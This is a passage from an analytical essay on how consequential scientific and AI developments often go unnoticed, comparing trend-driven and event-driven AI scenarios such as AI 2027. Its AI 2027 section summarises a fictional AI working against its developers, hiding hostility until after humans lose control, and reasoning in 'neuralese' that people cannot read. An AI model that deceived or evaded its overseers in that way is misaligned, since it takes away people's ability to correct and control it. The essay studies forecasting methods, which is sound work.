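Researchers who study citations call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it attracts little notice for years and then suddenly becomes popular. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) looked for such papers among 22 million with at least one citation, some more than a century old.

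Earlier studies had set arbitrary limits, such as a minimum number of quiet years. Ke and colleagues instead drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its best year, and measured how far the paper fell below that line on the way:

*B* = sum over the years of (*ℓ* − *c*) / max(1, *c*)

Here *c* is the number of citations in a given year and *ℓ* is the height of the line that year. If a paper gets 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8 citations in five successive years, the line runs through 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the shortfalls are 2, 4 and 6, and *B* is 12. A paper whose citations grew along the line would score 0. Dividing by *c* makes a shortfall count for less in a year when the paper already had many citations.

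Most papers had low scores, and the rest formed a long tail, with no gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. The top 1% scored above 33, and the highest score was 11,600. The 15 highest-scoring papers took between 46 and 101 years to gain recognition.

Several of these papers introduced methods. One, from 1958, describes how to make graphite oxide, and its citations began to rise sharply in 2007, after graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick) had become a major subject of research. Citations of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis, a way to summarise data with many variables, began to rise sharply in 2002.

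Researchers in a different field often discovered the overlooked work. For about 80% of the top 1,000 sleeping beauties, at least three quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own discipline. A 1977 study of friendships in a small group went almost unnoticed for decades until network scientists started using its data to test their methods. This fits the idea that a method may go unnoticed until other people have a use for it.

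Ke and colleagues conclude that late recognition is not exceptional, while others stress how unusual it is. *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) describes it as fairly rare and says that well-cited papers commonly get most of their credit within three to five years. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) cites an earlier finding that a deeply neglected paper's chance of being recognized drops quickly as the neglect continues. These views are compatible. Even 1% of millions of papers is a lot, but an important paper picked at random was probably noticed early in its own field.

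Researchers in the field noticed the transformer paper early, so it was never a sleeping beauty in this sense. Everyone else was slower to notice it. Recognition by one audience can be a very poor guide to recognition by another. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) gave each paper one score for late recognition by other scientists and another for late recognition in patents, and found almost no correlation between them (0.09).

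Among the general public, as Yang and colleagues' figures on news coverage suggest, missing important research is normal.

### Were the cases picked with hindsight?

People remember the transformer paper because it turned out to matter. NIPS accepted 678 other papers that year, and almost none of them were hailed either. Anyone who traces today's AI back to its origins will always find some papers that weren't hailed at the time. So we can't use the three cases to estimate how often unhailed developments prove consequential.

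Individual cases can show that hailed and consequential events diverge, since one good example is enough. The research on cables and citations also helps, because it began with complete collections instead of famous cases. Risi and colleagues counted every cable whose importance was overestimated or underestimated at the time.

Hindsight also distorts our view of the events that were hailed. AlphaGo and ChatGPT are still famous, but most people have forgotten the AI breakthroughs that newspapers celebrated but that came to nothing. This makes past judgments of what was important look more accurate than they were. The historian Matthew Connelly, who worked on the cable study, told Scientific American that he sees "a kind of narcissism of the present" in how readily people call things historic.

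The objection does show that obscurity is not a sign of importance. In the invented example, an unhailed development has only a 0.5% chance of being consequential, about half the average for all developments.

### Can hailing make an event matter?

A deeper objection is that hailing and consequence aren't separate. The historian William Sewell defines a historical event as a connected series of happenings that contemporaries recognise as notable and that permanently changes how a society works. By this definition, something nobody noticed at the time can't be a historical event. His example is the fall of the Bastille (Sewell 1996, *Historical events as transformations of structures*, later included in his book *Logics of History*, 2005).

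On the morning of 14 July 1789, a Parisian crowd broke into the Invalides, a military building, and took between thirty and forty thousand muskets with almost no resistance. They needed gunpowder too, so they crossed the city to the Bastille, a fortress that then held seven prisoners. Nearly a hundred attackers died there. Hardly anyone celebrates the taking of the Invalides, though the leading scholar of the Bastille attack thinks it was the decisive military action, because it showed that the royal troops wouldn't reliably fight the Parisians.

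The meaning of the attack on the Bastille took several days to settle. The crowd had sided with the National Assembly, but the Assembly first received the report as "disastrous news" and feared that the attack would strengthen the king. Then the king withdrew his troops and, on 17 July, came to Paris to accept the city's new government. By 20 July, deputies were defending the attack as a legitimate rising of the people. Sewell argues that they had worked out the modern idea of a revolution in the process, and that this idea shaped politics from then on.

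So the attack became more consequential because people interpreted it as a turning point. Something similar can happen in AI. ChatGPT and the fall in NVIDIA's shares after DeepSeek-R1 both mattered mostly because of how people reacted to them. The invented example leaves this out, because in it hailing an event has no effect on what happens next.

Publicity could narrow the divergence without eliminating it, by making some hailed developments consequential. If this happened to one in ten of the hailed developments that would otherwise be unimportant, it would add about 5 consequential developments to the original 10, all of them hailed. The share of hailed developments that prove consequential would double from 9% to 18%, and the share of consequential developments that people miss would fall from a half to a third.

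Sewell also thinks that social change usually comes in bursts and that an event can push it in a direction that earlier gradual changes didn't determine. This is a useful correction to the emphasis on slow processes. ChatGPT may be such an event, since companies had been improving language models for years but hadn't agreed that a general-purpose chatbot was the product to build.

His definition suits politics better than technology. A revolution consists largely of what people believe about who is in charge, so it can't happen without anyone noticing. A neural network's performance doesn't depend on public opinion. When Google put transformers into its translation service in 2018, the translations improved even for people who had never heard of the design.

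## What does this do to AI scenarios built around events?

A neural network can improve without anyone outside the laboratory noticing, but it is hard to build a story around progress that goes unnoticed. Writers of AI scenarios therefore tend to rely on launches, leaks, disasters and votes. If consequential developments often attract little attention, these scenarios may focus on the wrong things.

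In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener defined a scenario as an imagined sequence of events that draws attention to causes and decision points. Their book, *The Year 2000*, grew out of a commission chaired by the sociologist Daniel Bell. American Scientist (1998) quotes Bell as saying the aim was to sketch alternative futures, meaning the likely results of different choices, rather than to predict.

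By this definition every scenario contains events, but scenarios differ in what changes the course of the story. In an event-driven scenario, particular dated events change it, such as a theft or an accident. In a trend-driven scenario, the story follows from extending measured rates of change, such as growth in training compute, and the events mostly show how far the trends have gone. Kahn also wrote "surprise-free" scenarios, which largely continued existing trends, and he said the biggest surprise would be if one came true.

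Trends can mislead as badly as events. In a discussion printed in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), a journal issue from the same commission, the oceanographer Roger Revelle recalled a 1935 forecast that the United States would have 165 million people by 1990. The country already had 190 million by 1965. The forecast assumed that the low birth rates of the 1930s would continue, and Revelle said everybody ignored that assumption.

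### How an event-driven plot can mislead

A writer who borrows from famous events may build the plot around the wrong kind of development. The AI events people celebrated in the 2010s were mostly contests and demonstrations, so a plot modelled on them would have a program winning something in public and would probably leave out anything like the transformer or the scaling laws.

Characters may also understand events too quickly, because the writer knows what an advance will lead to and is tempted to let them know too. STaR, the 2022 precursor of reasoning models, came two and a half years before o1. If everyone in a story grasps an advance within a week, governments and competitors have time to respond that they may not have in reality.

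The most practical danger is planning to act only after a public signal. A government might decide to regulate AI strictly once a system causes a disaster. If AI improves through many small steps, that signal may never come, or may come too late. The political scientist Zbigniew Brzezinski complained in the 1967 discussion that the American government mostly creates institutions for managing a crisis after it has happened.

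These are criticisms of event-driven plots in general. The best-known AI scenario is guilty of less than its critics might expect.

### The turns in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a story, published in April 2025, about a fictional American company called OpenBrain that automates AI research. The authors aimed for predictive accuracy, which is more than Bell asked for. They wrote one period at a time without trying to reach a particular ending, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. These are the main turns, up to the end of 2027, in the version that ends badly:

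| Date in the story | Turn | Who notices first |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain trains Agent-1, which is very good at AI research | The company |
| Mid-2026 | China's leader starts pooling the country's AI research | Chinese officials and companies |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress | A small group at OpenBrain, a few dozen US officials, Chinese spies |
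| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | OpenBrain's leaders and the White House |
| March 2027 | Two new methods lead to Agent-3, which automates coding | The company |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain releases a cheaper version, Agent-3-mini, and announces human-level AI | Everyone |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 surpasses human AI researchers, and there are signs that it is working against them | OpenBrain's safety team and leaders |
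| October 2027 | A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo | The public |
| October 2027 | A committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | Company and government representatives |
| December 2027 | People probably lose their last plausible chance of control | Nobody |

Four of the ten turns are technical advances inside a company, and the public is among the first to notice only two. This is strong evidence against the claim that the plot depends on the wrong kind of development. The story also describes rates of progress throughout. AI speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September. AI 2027 bases the period up to the end of 2026 largely on extending straight-line trends in compute, algorithms and test scores, and warns that the later parts are much less certain.

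One of the March 2027 methods, called neuralese, is a good example of a quiet development. Neuralese lets a model pass its internal lists of numbers back to itself instead of writing its reasoning in words. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits of information. The internal lists contain thousands of numbers, so the method could carry more than 1,000 times as much.

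Researchers at Meta had published a version of this in 2024, but the scenario says no leading company was known to be using it. It guesses that the gain was too small to justify bringing back the LSTM's slow, step-by-step training. Like STaR, the method depends on other advances, and in the scenario it becomes worthwhile only once techniques improve and companies spend a larger share of their compute on the later stages of training.

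The criticism that characters understand too quickly is partly right. OpenBrain's staff use their discoveries almost immediately, and nobody spends two years following a mistaken rule, as real laboratories did after 2020. But the rest of the world is slower, and in May 2027 most academics, politicians and journalists still underestimate the pace of progress. The public first hears of Agent-4 about a month after OpenBrain develops it. By then OpenBrain is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so the month's delay is equivalent to about four years, close to the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT.

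The warning about public triggers fits the story better. The government sets up its oversight committee after the leak, and the committee's decision determines which of the story's two endings follows. In one, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, whose successors eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and humans stay in control. The White House was already nervous before the leak and might have acted anyway, but in the story the outcome depends on a whistleblower, a newspaper and one close vote. A reader who planned around it could come to expect a timely leak.

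In the bad ending of *AI 2027*, however, the AI systems do nothing openly hostile until 2030, more than two years after humans probably lost their last chance. In the meantime, people who had predicted disaster are mocked.

### What the 2021 essay got right

*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had used the same method before. He wrote *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote an imaginary history of 2022, treated it as true, wrote a history of 2023 that followed from it, and so on. He wanted to avoid the usual practice of choosing an ending and arranging events to reach it.

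*What 2026 looks like* describes a world where, by 2025, making models bigger is no longer fashionable. Developers are getting models to run longer before they answer, and using reinforcement learning to train whole systems built around a language model. This comes close to describing reasoning models, although o1 was released slightly earlier than that, in September 2024. The essay also has models writing notes to themselves in 2024, but with disappointing results.

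Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had asked what the obvious next step would be after each technology. For example, developers who have a model that predicts text can train it to write text as a chatbot, and can then train the chatbot to write notes on the way to a better answer. He predicted the size of models by extending the growth he had seen in work by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. He thought he had been lucky with the exact years.

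Kokotajlo's biggest technical mistake came from the famous events of the previous decade. His essay's milestone for 2025 is a program that plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as human experts. In the essay, developers build it by combining a language model with the game-playing methods of the 2010s, and games then become the training ground for AI assistants. He now calls this prediction totally wrong. Developers instead trained their agents on problems in mathematics, coding and web research. A good Diplomacy program appeared in 2022, but its methods were less general than he had expected.

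He also expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political territories, which mostly didn't happen, and expected companies to build chip factories faster than they did. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that American chip controls, which his essay places in 2024, came in 2022.

In a later comment, Kokotajlo called the underlying trends the skeleton of the story and the narrative its flesh. The trends have held up better than the narrative. This is only one essay, and people still read it partly because its predictions did well, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

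### Two plots from January 2020

Kokotajlo drew on both the game victories and the growth of language models. An exercise can separate them. Suppose two people in January 2020 each write a scenario that runs to 2026. One has a list of the AI events that made news in the 2010s, such as the wins at *Jeopardy!*, Go, poker and StarCraft. That person might write this:

- In 2021 a program beats the world champion at a harder video game.
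- In 2022 another wins at a game of negotiation, and a shocked government announces a national AI programme.
- In 2024 a company uses the same methods to control robots.
- By 2026 one program can master any game and is starting to do most jobs.

The scenario's 2022 entry is surprisingly good, since Meta announced Cicero, its Diplomacy program, in November of that year. But OpenAI released ChatGPT eight days later, and the scenario includes no language models at all. Its best idea is that a public demonstration would suddenly change what companies and governments did. ChatGPT had that effect, not the demonstration the scenario described.

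The other writer has the new scaling-law preprint and the AI Index's figure that compute in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months. This is growth of 2^(12/3.4), or about 11.5 times a year. Assume, as a rough guess, that a large language model took 100 petaflop-days to train at the start of 2020. The 2020 formula for compute then gives these losses:

| Date | Compute on the trend (operations) | Predicted loss | What happened |
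|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 2 × 10^22 | 2.03 | GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 |
| August 2022 | 5 × 10^24 | 1.54 | GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 |
| January 2026 | 2 × 10^28 | 1.01 | Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 |

The trend starts too low, by a factor of about 16 for GPT-3 and 4 for GPT-4 (using the estimate in *AI 2027*). By 2026 it is more than 200 times the compute of most of Anthropic's models. This is the mistake in Revelle's population example, in the opposite direction. No company could keep multiplying the cost of a training run at close to that rate.

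Even so, the scaling plot gets the main development right, that language models keep improving as companies spend more on them. It also includes a warning, because Kaplan and colleagues expected their formulas to contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop-days. This trend reaches that point in ln 100 / ln 11.5 ≈ 1.9 years, or late 2021, and DeepMind published its correction in March 2022. The close match is partly luck, since the starting point is a guess and Kaplan and colleagues gave their figure only to within a factor of ten.

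A predicted loss of 1.54 doesn't show whether a model can hold a conversation. The loss curves also gave no indication of ChatGPT's 100 million users, the chip controls, or the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models. A writer who used only the curves would have understood why AI was improving but would have been surprised by almost everything people did in response.

The exercise is unfair to the first writer because anyone doing it today knows which curve to choose. In 2020, extending the progress of self-driving cars would have been just as natural. Kokotajlo's essay is better evidence because he had to choose his trends in advance, and there too the growth of language models was a better guide than the game victories.

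### Forecasters who follow rates

Expert opinion still shifts with events. Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast on the subject, recalls that forecasts of very powerful AI within a few years spread widely in the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models. Later that year, people expected it to take even longer than they had before those models.

Some forecasters look at trends rather than individual launches. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) compared how fast METR's time horizons had doubled over different periods in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. The doubling time was about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer record. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jump.

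The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has also changed its forecasts mostly because of measured rates. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, in large part because it used a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because time horizons were doubling faster and partly because of one impressive new model.

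In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their forecasts only slightly earlier. They had become dissatisfied with time horizons because nobody knows what length of task would correspond to full automation. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Their method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate, so an uplift of 1.5 becomes 2 after one doubling and 3 after two.

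Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much bigger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The biggest reason was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which matches 80% of a doubling on a log scale (2^0.8, or about 1.74). They judged this to be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even under their most aggressive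 model in August, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4%.

They then extended several measured rates, including the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated. These simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, and a later date when they also required the speed-up to have been 1.2-fold in May.

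The forecasters changed their minds chiefly because of an estimated rate, without a public demonstration. But they were late to notice the acceleration. METR's comparison period ended in October 2025, so the acceleration may have been building for months when they changed their forecasts so little in August. They learned about it from a report by evaluators who had special access to the company. Somebody has to measure a trend and publish the result before others can act on it, and the publication is itself an event.

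If METR is right, *AI 2027* predicted too small a research speed-up, but it seems to have predicted too much compute. In the scenario, OpenBrain's public model of late 2025 took 10^27 operations to train, ten times the upper limit that Kaplan gave for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Other companies may have used more compute than Anthropic.

Not everyone draws the same conclusions. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) saw strong evidence that AI would automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many sceptics remain.

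### The case for events

The popular blogger Scott Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* in a livelier style, and it probably reached far more people as a story than it would have as a set of charts. The story form also made it somewhat less credible. Collier told Kokotajlo that parts of it had felt like science fiction to her.

Kokotajlo's main defence is that writing a story forces the author to check each step. This may reveal plot holes in a future that sounded plausible, or show that one that sounded crazy consists of sensible steps. While writing the 2021 essay, he started to wonder how chatbots would learn to talk about their own feelings and desires, a question he hadn't thought to ask before.

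Each added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true. If a plot has ten turns, and each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all ten happening is 0.7^10, or about 3%. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland accepted this trade-off but argued that specific hypotheses are valuable even when a particular one is unlikely.

An event can also stand for a trend. *AI 2027* suggests that if neuralese never arrives, models may start reasoning in artificial languages that people find hard to read, with much the same effect on the story. Its underlying forecast is that people will lose the ability to follow a model's reasoning, and neuralese is one way that could happen. Using an event this way is reasonable, but it makes the forecast harder to test, because an author can excuse almost any failed prediction by saying that it stood for something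 broader.

Public shocks redirect money and policy, which is the best argument for including them in scenarios. ChatGPT set off a rush of investment that no one would have predicted from training loss curves. If Brzezinski was right that governments mostly act after a crisis, a scenario without one will probably get their behaviour wrong. Events therefore belong in the parts of a scenario about investors, voters and governments, but they are a much weaker guide to what AI systems will be able to do.

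### Changes to how people write scenarios

*The Current state of scenario development* (2007), a review of the field's methods, reports that most of them give very little guidance on creating the story. Better habits in creating it could avoid several of the problems with event-driven plots, though each habit has a drawback.

Scenario writers can give a development and its recognition separate dates. For the transformer, they would date the paper to June 2017, recognition by language researchers to later that year, and wide public recognition to 2023. They then have to decide who acts between those dates and who would have acted differently with more information. *AI 2027* already does this in places, most clearly in the months when officials know about Agent-2 and the public doesn't. This requires more guesswork, since there is little data on how long recognition takes and every extra date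 is another chance to be wrong. Readers also have to keep track of what each character knows.

A scenario can also include an important development that almost none of its characters notice. The writer can't know what the real one will be, so they have to invent one and give it a date and a size. For example, a method published in 2028 might cut the compute needed for a given result tenfold, while only one company realises this for 18 months. This is useful for testing plans such as a law that covers only models above a certain amount of training compute. The law would miss that company's models, even if they were as capable as the ones it was meant to cover.

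A scenario writer can use an unnoticed development to explain any outcome, so the writer should decide its effect before working out the rest of the plot. Unnoticed developments also rarely matter (about one in 200 did in the earlier invented example), so a scenario with many that do would be unrealistic, and one is probably enough.

Planners can tie their triggers to measured rates of progress instead of public events. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a trigger of this kind that is already in Anthropic's safety policy. The policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to AI research. The threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress that fast and AI is plausibly the cause.

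Informed people can disagree about whether a company has reached such a threshold even when it is defined by a number. Anthropic stated in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this one. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on its report, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's best estimate is right at the threshold, and its range of 1.3 to 3 extends well to either side, so the report can't settle the question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also notes that Anthropic redacted some of the report, which makes it harder for outsiders to check.

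Rates take time to measure as well. The highest score on the ECI has lately risen by about 14 points a year, or 3.5 points every three months. If that pace doubled, the score would rise by 7 points in three months. The extra 3.5 points is only as wide as the 90% interval for DeepSeek-R1's score, so someone relying on public scores might need several more months to be confident that progress had sped up. A lower threshold would give earlier warning but more false alarms.

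A company that has to slow down when a measurement reaches a set threshold also has a reason to measure favourably or late. Planners could set a deadline for an independent estimate and treat the threshold as crossed if none appears. The company would then sometimes have to slow down only because the evaluators were late.
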